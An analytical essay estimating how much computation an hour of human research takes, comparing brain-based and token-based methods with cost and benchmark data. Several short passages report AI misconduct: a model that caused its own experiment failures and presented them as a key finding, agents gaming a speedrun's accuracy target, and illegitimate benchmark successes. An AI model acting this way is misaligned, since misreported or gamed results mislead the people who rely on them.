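The number of tokens a model uses for each token of human thought varies widely by task. GPT-5 needed roughly 3 to 30 on METR's software tasks and less than one for translation. On NanoGPT, the ratio is 500 to 1,500 counting every token in the log, or 75 to 225 excluding cached input.

The rate also varies between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They tied on its index of general ability, but at their highest settings Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000, nearly three times as many. Astra didn't necessarily use less computation, because it may use more per token.

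Artificial Analysis doesn't time people on its tasks, so its data can't provide a figure for tokens per human hour, but they do show how quickly such a figure can go out of date. As a coding agent, Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a third as many tokens per task. A figure measured on Sol in August could have been three times too high for Astra in September.

### Work that falls short

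AI systems have not yet produced acceptable results on much research work, however many tokens they used. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work done by Epoch AI's staff, such as planning a research project and designing a chart, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee.

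Hong and her colleagues warn against crediting a model that meets 65 percent of the requirements with 65 percent of the hours, since it may be meeting the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone relying on that report would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which might take longer than doing the work from the start.

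As AI systems improve, they can do more research tasks. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For that task, a forecaster could divide the number of tokens used by the minutes saved.

AI agents are still far from finding new methods as good as researchers' in one test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they haven't seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, even though the agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in GPU time. Judgment is also a weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design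 new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

Any measured number of tokens per human hour is therefore an average over the kinds of work that models can already do. That work may take relatively few tokens because it tends to have clear goals and results that are easy to check, which is also why it was automated early. As models take on harder work, the average could rise even if every existing task takes fewer tokens than before.

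The work that agents finish may also be worth less than it seems. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun judged that about half of the speedup GPT-5.5 found, and 60 percent of what Opus 4.8 found, was good enough to adopt. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the contest's exact accuracy target, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish. Counting only the part worth adopting nearly doubles the estimated tokens per human hour.

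### Failed attempts and the cost of checking

Suppose that an attempt uses T tokens and succeeds with probability p, and that anyone can see at no cost whether it worked. The agent tries until it succeeds. It always pays for one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started, so the expected total E satisfies:

E = T + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = T ÷ p

If an attempt takes 4 million tokens and succeeds half the time, an accepted result takes 8 million tokens on average. At a success rate of 10 percent, it takes 40 million. In 2025, Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues introduced the same calculation in terms of money as the "cost-of-pass", and METR also describes it.

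The formula assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Benchmarks often report a success rate across many tasks instead. A model with a 50 percent success rate might solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the others, so retrying wouldn't help. The formula would predict 8 million tokens for each accepted result, but the solvable tasks would take 4 million each, and no number of tokens would be enough for the rest.

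Checking the work usually takes computation or human time too. To confirm that apparent improvements on the NanoGPT task were real, METR reran each of those solutions more than 40 times, even though the task's result was a single number. A person has to read a research plan or an analysis to check it.

Let the task take a person L hours, and let checking each attempt take h hours. The agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so the checker spends h/p hours. The time saved is L − h/p, and the tokens per hour saved are:

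(T ÷ p) ÷ (L − h ÷ p) = T ÷ (p × L − h)

Take a four-hour task with 4 million tokens per attempt and half an hour of checking. At a success rate of 50 percent, the agent uses 8 million tokens and the checker spends an hour, so three hours are saved:

| Success rate | Tokens per accepted result | Hours spent checking | Hours saved | Tokens per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 4 million | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 million |
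| 50 percent | 8 million | 1 | 3 | 2.7 million |
| 20 percent | 20 million | 2.5 | 1.5 | 13 million |
| 12.5 percent | 32 million | 4 | 0 | no finite number |

A drop in the success rate from 100 to 20 percent would multiply the tokens per hour by five if checking took no time, and by about twelve if checking each attempt took half an hour. In the half-hour case, a person would be better off doing the task alone at any success rate below 12.5 percent, however cheap tokens are.

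An AI system could do the checking instead. If a check takes C tokens and is always right, an accepted result takes (T + C) ÷ p tokens and no human time. But an AI checker that tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes the agent makes will accept some bad results, and the savings from those are lost when somebody discovers them.

### Whether longer tasks take more tokens per hour

There are several reasons to expect an eight-hour task to take more than eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A forecaster who measures short tasks and scales up in proportion could therefore underestimate the tokens that long tasks need.

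Input tokens grow faster than the number of steps partly because the agent rereads a longer history. The agent in the caching example, which sends 10.9 million input tokens over 100 steps, would send 164 million over 400 steps, or 15 times as many for four times the work. But the amount of new text grows only about fourfold, from 210,000 tokens to 810,000. If the cache works, most of the additional input tokens are logged but not recomputed, though attention over the longer context still takes extra computation.

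Other factors also affect how much new text an agent writes. On a long task, it has to plan, check its own work and recover from mistakes, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* lists these among its reasons for allowing up to 70 million tokens per workday. An agent also lacks much of an experienced colleague's knowledge of a project, and may explore many approaches that the colleague would have ruled out at once. But people pursue failed approaches too. The NanoGPT contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the human baseline already includes those hours.

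The NanoGPT runs show what happens when an agent begins to run out of ideas. At its expenditure horizon of $3,300, Opus 4.8 had found a speedup of about 1.3 percent. The rest of the $10,000 brought it only to about 1.5 percent, which METR's human rate values at 24 hours of work. Over the whole run, the cost was:

$10,000 ÷ 24 ≈ $420 per human hour

This is nearly three times the cost at the horizon, for the same model on the same problem. It also depends heavily on how much a 1 percent speedup is assumed to cost when people do the work. When METR raised that assumption from $1,000 to $10,000, the cost of the whole run fell from $1,000 to $100 per human hour.

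In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the same thing was happening across generations of models. METR had shown that the length of tasks models can do was growing exponentially. If the cost was growing even faster, part of that progress came from spending more, and the newest abilities would be too expensive to use.

Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew as METR raised the budget per task. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. He called the point with the lowest hourly cost on each model's curve its "sweet spot", and the point where a larger budget barely extended the horizon its "saturation point".

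At their most cost-effective, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more as their performance neared its limit. GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's older model o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord considered moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. But he was wary of the figures for OpenAI's models because METR seemed to have priced them at the rates of o1, an especially expensive model.

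A 2026 reply re-examined METR's records of individual runs and found much lower costs. The median cost of GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length.

The difference comes from how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths, so success on a few very long tasks raises the horizon. To reach its full horizon, a model needs a budget large enough for those long tasks, although most of the others cost much less. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half. For the models in the reply, this overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

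According to the reply, leading models complete tasks near their time horizon for about 3 percent of the human cost, and that share has not risen with successive models. Capping spending on each task at 1/4, or even 1/32, of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and the time horizon within the cap still doubled about every three months.

The reply is right that a maximum budget isn't what a typical task costs. Its figures are biased low, however, because they cover only successful runs, and at any given length a model probably succeeds at the cheaper tasks. Including failed runs raised the costs of some older reasoning models considerably, though not to human levels. A benchmark's spending limit can also lower the figures. Many software benchmarks stop a run after $1 to $10, even on tasks that would take a person weeks, according to The Decoder. If a run with a $10 limit succeeds at an 80-hour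 task, it cost at most 12.5 cents per human hour.

This disagreement arises because a model's cost per task can rise for two reasons. Suppose it rises from $1 to $10. If the tasks would now take a person ten hours instead of one, an hour of work still costs $1, and the forecaster's estimate of tokens per hour doesn't change. If the tasks are the same length but the model generates ten times as much reasoning for each, an hour of work takes ten times as many tokens. That increase can't continue for many model generations before the model costs more than a person.

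The evidence so far mostly suggests that larger tasks explain the higher spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single 19-day run of one of the longest tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, cost $2,600. A programmer paid $150 an hour earns that in about 17 hours. The NanoGPT runs suggest that Ord's worry still applies to problems where experts have already made the easy improvements. In those runs, the newer models' progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of their spending, so each further gain of the same size cost about twice as much as the one before.

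### How much inference OpenAI's researchers use

The largest published figures for research come from OpenAI, which reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day.

Turning dollars into tokens requires a price and a mix of tokens. Suppose that 85 percent of the tokens are cached input, 13 percent fresh input and 2 percent output, which is close to the share of output in the RE-Bench runs. Artificial Analysis lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and a 90 percent discount on cached input for both. The average price per million tokens is then:

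GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.85 × $0.40 + 0.13 × $4 + 0.02 × $20 = $1.26

GPT-6 Astra: 0.85 × $1 + 0.13 × $10 + 0.02 × $50 = $3.15

| Daily spending | Tokens per day at Sol's price | Tokens per day at Astra's price | FLOP per hour of an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 480 million | 190 million | 0.7 to 1.8 × 10^18 |
| $7,000 | 5.6 billion | 2.2 billion | 0.8 to 2.1 × 10^19 |

The last column again assumes 100 billion active parameters and no computation for cached input. The lower figures are based on Astra's price, but if Astra costs more because it is a larger model, the real difference is smaller.

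For every hour the median researcher works, OpenAI's chips may perform around 10^18 operations on that person's behalf. This figure doesn't measure the computation needed to replace an hour of research, because people at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. The agents may also do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as monitoring training runs overnight or trying twenty versions of an experiment instead of three.

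The speed of the increase also suggests that daily spending doesn't measure what it takes to replace a researcher. The median researcher was spending $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, and spending rose about fortyfold in under five months, while the models were getting better. Researchers were much more likely handing over more work.

Dividing the $600 by OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday also doesn't give the cost of an agent-workday. The $600 is for the median researcher, whereas the 3.1 is based on the total running time of all agents across the research organization, which heavy users raise considerably. For example, if five researchers' agents run for 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3 and 10.5 workdays, the total is 15.5, or 3.1 per person, but the median researcher has only one agent-workday. If that researcher spends $600, an agent-workday costs $600, whereas the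 division would give $194.

The number of tokens per hour of research depends on how many extra hours the agents provide. METR cites two self-reported estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity, about twofold from its own survey and about fourfold from Anthropic, with strong warnings about both. If agents doubled the output of OpenAI's median researcher, $600 a day would buy the equivalent of eight extra hours, at $75 and 60 million of Sol's tokens each. If they quadrupled it, the same money would buy 24 extra hours, at $25 and 20 million tokens each. Both token counts are similar to the 15 to 45 million per human hour from NanoGPT, but they apply only to agents directed by a researcher.

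## Which assumptions account for the gap

The 600-fold gap depends on the values assumed for the brain's FLOP/s, the model's active parameters and the number of tokens in an hour of work. It also depends on whether the forecaster counts operations or chip time. A reasonable person could choose differently on any of these, and some alternatives remove most of the gap.

### Changing one assumption at a time

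Each row below makes one change to the reference case and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Brain method, FLOP per hour | Token method, FLOP per hour | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^15 | 600 |
| 100,000 tokens per hour (GPT-5, low end) | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^16 | 180 |
| 1 million tokens per hour (GPT-5, high end) | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^17 | 18 |
| 3.7 million tokens per hour (RE-Bench), all input fresh | 3.6 × 10^18 | 7.4 × 10^17 | 5 |
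| The same, with 85 percent of tokens cached | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 32 |
| 50 billion active parameters | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^15 | 1,200 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 200 |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| Brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^15 | 60 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^15 | 60,000 |
| Chip capacity at 10 percent utilization, token side only | 3.6 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^16 | 60 |

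Switching to the task-matched range for GPT-5 from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* narrows the gap by a factor of 3 to 30. Using the RE-Bench total narrows it further, but only if the model reprocessed all of its input every time. With ordinary caching, the ratio rises back to 32.

Lowering the brain figure to 10^14 FLOP/s would divide the estimate by ten in any other row that uses 10^15. One commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a blog post about how many human-level AI systems could run at first, considers 10^14 a better guess than 10^15.

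The utilization row is correct under only one interpretation of the brain anchor. At 10 percent utilization, a chip that performs 6 × 10^15 useful operations could have performed 6 × 10^16 in the same time. If 10^15 FLOP/s counts the operations that a brain-like program actually carries out, that program would also leave most of a chip idle. With equal utilization, both totals would rise by the same factor and the ratio would still be 600. But people who say that one H100 matches one brain are comparing the brain with the chip's rated speed. On their interpretation, only the token total rises, and the ratio falls to 60. Counting useful operations on both sides seems more natural, because the brain estimate started as a count of operations.

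Some combinations reverse the gap. With 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain and the RE-Bench total:

Brain method: 3,600 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per hour

Token method: 2 × 10^11 × 3.7 × 10^6 = 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP per hour

The token method now gives twice as much as the brain method. Using GPT-5's 1 million tokens an hour and counting chip capacity at 10 percent utilization brings the token figure to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, more than five times the brain figure. At the other extreme, with a brain at 10^17 FLOP/s and a model with 50 billion active parameters, the brain figure is 120,000 times the token figure.

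### Which uncertainty matters most

Because the inputs multiply and divide, it helps to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where they add and subtract:

log(gap ratio) = log(3,600) + log(brain FLOP/s) − log(FLOP per token) − log(tokens per hour)

If the inputs vary independently, the variance of the result is the sum of their variances. If their distributions also have the same shape, each input's variance is proportional to the square of the width of its range.

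| Input | Range | Width in orders of magnitude | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4 | 16 | 76% |
| Tokens per hour | 30,000 to 3.7 million | 2.1 | 4.4 | 21% |
| FLOP per token | 1 to 6 × 10^11 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3% |

This breakdown is an illustration rather than a published finding, and it depends on the ranges assumed. If the brain's range were 10^14 to 10^16, tokens per hour would be the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 49 percent of the variance, compared with 45 percent for the brain. If the token range extended up to the 45 million an hour implied by the NanoGPT speedrun, the brain's share would be 60 percent.

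The same ranges also show that the figure of 600 is unreliable. If each range is a 90 percent interval of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median gap ratio is 44, with a 90 percent interval from about 0.2 to 9,000. The token method then has about a one in eight chance of giving the larger number.

Price per token and token count aren't independent, because a stronger model may need fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis' *GPT-5.5* describes that model as OpenAI's first scale-up in pre-training since GPT-4.5, at twice GPT-5.4's price per token. If GPT-5.5 needed half as many tokens for the same job, the job would cost the same. An analyst who multiplied GPT-5.5's price per token by GPT-5.4's token count would then get twice the correct total.

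Among models available at the same time, then, high computation per token tends to go with low token counts, and the two partly cancel. Between generations, both can fall together. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed its immediate predecessor while generating fewer tokens, at a third of the price for each. (A lower price doesn't prove that the model does less computation, but it is consistent with that.)

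Neither a negative nor a positive correlation between tokens per hour and FLOP per token changes which input matters most. The brain's share of the variance rises to 83 percent at a correlation of −0.5 and falls to 71 percent at +0.5.

Most of the uncertainty about the gap comes from the brain figure, but that figure has no effect on how much computation an existing AI system uses. In an estimate of the AI system's computation alone, tokens per hour account for 88 percent of the variance and FLOP per token for the rest. Forecasters who need only that estimate would narrow it by timing more people and agents on the same research tasks, not by learning more about synapses.

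### A check from prices

In 2025, caseymilkweed matched an hour of expert labor to half an H100-hour by comparing $6 of model use (from about $80 for 13 hours' work) with the roughly $12 an hour that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, then charged for an H100. At the chip's 8-bit peak, the result equals the brain method's figure. At the 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, it is half as much:

1,800 seconds × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

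The match doesn't survive an update. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives an AWS price of $5.97 per H100-hour for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised rate at $3.53 and an index of actual transactions with smaller cloud companies at $2.74. Suppose that an hour of labor still takes $6 of tokens:

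| Price of an H100-hour | H100-hours for $6 | FLOP at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| $12 (AWS, 2025) | 0.5 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| $5.97 (AWS, October 2026) | 1.0 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October 2026) | 1.7 | 6.1 × 10^18 |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 2.2 | 7.9 × 10^18 |

The work is the same in every row, and so is the chip. The answer more than quadruples because rents are lower.

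The $6 figure is also out of date, and it was always rough. The agents in RE-Bench cost about $123 per eight-hour run, or $15 an hour, without proper caching. In 2026, tokens cost about $1 to $4 per human hour for the analysts' work and $15 to $45 for the NanoGPT work. At $2.74 per H100-hour, these 2026 costs equal between a third of an H100-hour and 16 H100-hours. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak for an hour performs as many operations as the brain estimate for an hour, so the range is also a third to 16 times the brain estimate.

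Prices differ from computation for several reasons. The price of a token covers the AI company's profit and the time its chips spend waiting for requests. The rent for a chip covers another company's profit, plus electricity, buildings and the hours when nobody rents it. Suppose that 80 percent of the token price is profit and that the chips run at 10 percent of their 8-bit peak:

Chip rent: $6 × 0.2 = $1.20

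Chip time: $1.20 ÷ $2.74 = 0.44 hours

Useful operations: 0.44 × 3,600 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.1 ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The brain method's figure is 11 times that, which falls between the two RE-Bench rows. Other plausible margins and utilizations would raise or lower it several-fold.

Scarcity also distorts prices. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, H100 rental prices rose 40 percent in early 2026 as demand for Claude and open models grew sharply. If token prices had stayed the same, the estimate of computation per hour of labor from caseymilkweed's method would have fallen by 29 percent, even though no model had become more efficient.

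The price of tokens is more useful as an upper limit on computation than as an estimate of it. Unless an AI company sells tokens below cost, the chip time used to produce $6 of them costs at most $6. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that is at most 2.2 H100-hours, or 1.6 × 10^19 operations at the chip's peak 8-bit rate.

### What could explain the remaining gap

The brain-based and token-based estimates still differ by a factor of 18 to 180 when the token counts come from finished software tasks. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true. They have different implications for longer research tasks.

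| Explanation | Prediction as AI systems take on longer research tasks |
|---|---|
| The brain budget is larger than the work needs | Computation per human hour stays far below 3.6 × 10^18 for every kind of task |
| Tokens undercount human thought | Models need many tokens per human word wherever people think without words, however long the task is |
| Models are more efficient than brains at these tasks | The gap depends on the kind of task, and grows on any given task as models improve |
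| Models are not yet doing the same work | Tokens per human hour rise, and the gap shrinks, as models take on work they now fail at |

### Whether the brain budget is larger than the work needs

Carlsmith claimed only that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, so it would not be surprising if the figure were higher than necessary. If that explains the gap, the gap should remain for tasks that take weeks.

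MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, is the best available test. The model doesn't get the original source code, and Epoch AI explains that the new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests the model hasn't seen. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of these tasks in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI believe it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. At about $1 per million tokens, the price SemiAnalysis estimated for this model's work as an agent, that is about 250 million tokens:

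250 million ÷ 680 ≈ 370,000 tokens per human hour

250 million ÷ 80 ≈ 3.1 million tokens per human hour

With 100 billion active parameters, the gap ratio is between 6 and 49 if all the input is uncached. If 85 percent of the tokens are cached, which is more likely given the low price, the ratio is between 38 and 325. So the gap is at least as large on a task many times longer than those in RE-Bench.

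Costs on METR's tasks support the same conclusion. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting*, the 2026 reply to Ord, found that among tasks models completed, cost as a share of a human's pay didn't rise with task length. The share even fell, probably because models succeed only on the cheaper long tasks. To reduce that bias, the author also looked at tasks short enough for a model to complete 80 percent of the time, and again found no upward trend from one model to the next. The costs are rough because the author priced each run's tokens as if half were input and half output, which overstates the cost of cached input.

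A brain-based estimate that is too high can't explain the whole gap. If 10^15 were 30 times too high, correcting it would shrink the gap by a factor of 30 for every task, but the differences between tasks would remain. For example, improving the NanoGPT record takes about ten times as many tokens per human hour as the analysts' work.

### Whether tokens undercount human thought

People do much of their thinking without words, so a count of inner speech could miss most of it. If so, models should need about one token for each token of a person's inner speech on tasks that people do in words, and many more on tasks they do in pictures or by feel.

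The measurements fit this loosely, since the number of model tokens per human token rises from translation to software tasks to NanoGPT. But the tasks also get harder in that order, so difficulty could explain the rise equally well. Task length alone doesn't seem to matter much. The MirrorCode task would take a person weeks, but Opus 4.7 used only 12 to 100 tokens for each token of the thinking-rate estimate, or about 2 to 16 without cached input.

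A task-matched estimate doesn't use the speed of human thought, so undercounting can explain only the part of the gap that disappears after the switch to finished work. On a logarithmic scale, that part is between a fifth and a little over half of the original 600-fold gap.

### Whether models are more efficient than brains at these tasks

Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes a person about a minute, which the brain method counts as 6 × 10^16 FLOP. A chip needs only one FLOP. The difference arises because brains are badly suited to long multiplication, so it doesn't show that the brain estimate is wrong by that factor. Brains could also be poorly suited to writing standard code, though to a lesser degree, since a model has read far more programs than any programmer and doesn't have to look things up or type.

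This explanation fits the differences between tasks. The gap is large for building dashboards and rebuilding existing programs, where models have many examples to draw on, and almost disappears for improving heavily optimized code by another 1 percent. The explanation also fits the trend over time. Newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek need fewer tokens or fewer active parameters for similar work, so the gap on a given task keeps growing. An overestimate of the brain's computation alone would not explain that growth.

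Both formulas leave out the computation used for learning. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. A training run close to 10^26 FLOP, the limit Anthropic disclosed for most of its 2026 models, uses about 100 times as many. Models may need little computation for an hour of familiar work because they have had so much more practice. If so, the saving won't carry over to research problems that nobody has seen before.

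Models may use fewer operations than the brain-based estimate because the tasks suit them, or because the estimate is too high. It is hard to tell which from tasks that models do well, since both explanations imply the same low number of operations. Tasks that people still do better are more informative. On NanoGPT, the gap with caching is only a factor of 3 to 8, which suggests that part of the larger gap on other tasks exists because those tasks suit models.

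### Whether models are doing the same work yet

The hours of research that models can't yet do may be much more expensive than the ones they can. Suppose that four-fifths of a researcher's hours take 1 million tokens each, while the remaining fifth take 45 million, the top of the NanoGPT range:

0.8 × 1 million + 0.2 × 45 million = 9.8 million tokens per hour

If all input is fresh, that is 2 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, and the gap ratio is under 2. A minority of hard hours could close almost the whole gap. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* similarly suggests that work needing more context and judgment could raise the average from around 10 million tokens per workday to tens or hundreds of millions.

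The average certainly leaves out much of the work. Opus 4.7 leads on MirrorCode with 56 percent, and every model fails the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. At OpenAI, people still do most of the planning and often have to step in on longer tasks.

One model of failure predicts how fast the gap should close. *Agent economics* recounts Toby Ord's 2025 argument that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, as radioactive atoms decay. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. If H is the length at which it succeeds half the time and each attempt uses c tokens per human hour, then for a task of length L:

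tokens per human hour of accepted work = c × 2^(L ÷ H)

The computation needed doubles each time the task gets longer by H. An 18-fold gap on single attempts would close when the task is 4.2 times as long as H, and a 180-fold gap when it is 7.5 times as long. If H is 16 hours, the gap would close for tasks of about 70 to 120 hours.

Agents' success rates seem to fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. With a constant failure rate, the length at which an agent succeeds half the time is 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 16 hours or more for the first length and 3 to 4 hours for the second, a ratio of at least 4. Opus 4.7's success on a program worth at least 80 hours would also be unlikely with a 16-hour half-life, which would give it at most a 3 percent chance per attempt. Tests may explain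 the difference, because an agent that can check its program's output can find and fix mistakes that would otherwise make it fail. Much research offers no such check.

METR's tasks are no longer well suited to detecting rising token counts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR's updated set contains relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Removing them raises the tokens per real success by about a fifth, which is small compared with the 18-fold gap, although someone still has to identify the false successes.

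Evidence from even larger projects is vague. In a summary, the software company ZenML describes SWE Marathon as a benchmark of programming projects that take billions of tokens and would take people hundreds of hours. That suggests roughly 10 million tokens per human hour, several times the MirrorCode figure. The gap ratio would then be about 2 if all input is fresh, or 12 if 85 percent of the tokens are cached.

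Total token use depends on both how hard the work is and how much of it is done, so it doesn't show how many tokens an hour of human work takes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* puts the firm's own use at just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 31 million for each hour an employee works. If all of those tokens were as productive as in the firm's published examples, every employee would get 8 to 35 hours of extra human work per hour. The examples probably show agents at their best, and the average token achieves less. People are also giving agents bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users requesting more than eight hours' worth of human work grew faster than the shares for shorter jobs, though from a low base. These figures count requests and don't show how many of the jobs succeeded.

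The explanation that best fits the evidence is that models use computation more efficiently than brains on tasks that suit them, and that the average leaves out the hardest work. The brain-based estimate may well also be too high, but current data can't show by how much. Task length matters less than forecasts of rising compute requirements imply, because the gap shrinks on problems where good ideas are scarce, and those problems can be short.

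### Whether rough agreement means anything

In some of these comparisons, the two estimates are within a factor of five of each other, which could mean that the methods measure the same thing.

The best argument that the agreement between the two estimates is more than coincidence is that they could easily have disagreed. Before anyone had built a useful language model, an hour of research might have seemed to need anything from 10^10 to 10^30 FLOP. If every order of magnitude in that range was equally likely, the chance of landing within a factor of ten of the brain-based estimate was only 10 percent. Agreement also has a plausible explanation. Brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, and a given skill may require a minimum amount of computation however the learner is built. Evolution and engineers would then both approach that minimum. Consistent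 with this, language models far smaller than today's couldn't do this work at all.

However, the same reasoning makes the reference case unimpressive, since it had a 28 percent chance of landing within a factor of 600 in either direction. The closest matches also depend on favorable choices, such as counting all of RE-Bench's input as fresh or dividing one 2025 price by another.

Wages and chip prices alone could make the two estimates match. Ord uses $120 an hour for a software engineer. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that pays for 44 H100-hours, or about 3 × 10^19 useful operations at 10 percent utilization, nine times the brain anchor. Companies have little reason to use agents that need much more than that, so few such agents will appear in data about real work. Below that limit, developers have a reason to let agents use more tokens as long as the results improve. Token counts would therefore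 tend to settle somewhat below the wage limit, which is also where the brain anchor happens to be in 2026. If chips were a hundredth of the price, the limit would be 900 times the brain anchor.

The speed at which token-based estimates fall also makes it more likely that their agreement with brain-based ones is a coincidence. caseymilkweed notes that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years, or at least twentyfold a year. Computation fell by less, because the price drop includes cheaper chips and lower margins. But anything that falls twentyfold a year goes from ten times the brain's figure to a tenth of it in about a year and a half. A quantity that starts above the brain's figure and keeps falling is almost certain to come close to it at some point.

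If brains and models shared a minimum near the brain's figure, the computation models need for a given task would stop falling there. For ordinary software work, it has already fallen to between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP per hour, 36 to 360 times below the brain's figure, and efficiency is still improving. A minimum might still exist for the research that models can't do. On present evidence, a match between the two estimates within a factor of two or five is a coincidence, but agreement within a few orders of magnitude weakly supports the view that 10^15 FLOP/s isn't wildly wrong.

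## What each method implies for the number of AI researchers

Whatever causes the gap between the brain-based and token-based figures, it carries over in full to any headcount based on them:

workers = FLOP available per day ÷ (FLOP per hour of work × hours worked per day)

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI worked out such a headcount for OpenAI. From press reports, they estimated that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models. At the chips' peak 8-bit speed, that would be:

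480,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP per day

Their figure of 10^25 is about an eighth of this because they had already allowed for a utilization of 5 to 30 percent.

They then estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from both computation and usage. Dividing 10^25 FLOP per day by GPT-5's 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens. The usage estimate starts from the around 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter as many for outside developers brings the total to 20 trillion. The blend of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion.

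| Basis of the count | Needed per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking rate, 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's software tasks, 8 hours | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain anchor, 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 116,000 |
| Brain anchor, 8 hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |

Denain and his colleagues didn't know how much human thought a GPT-5 token is worth, so they combined the two token-based counts. This gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

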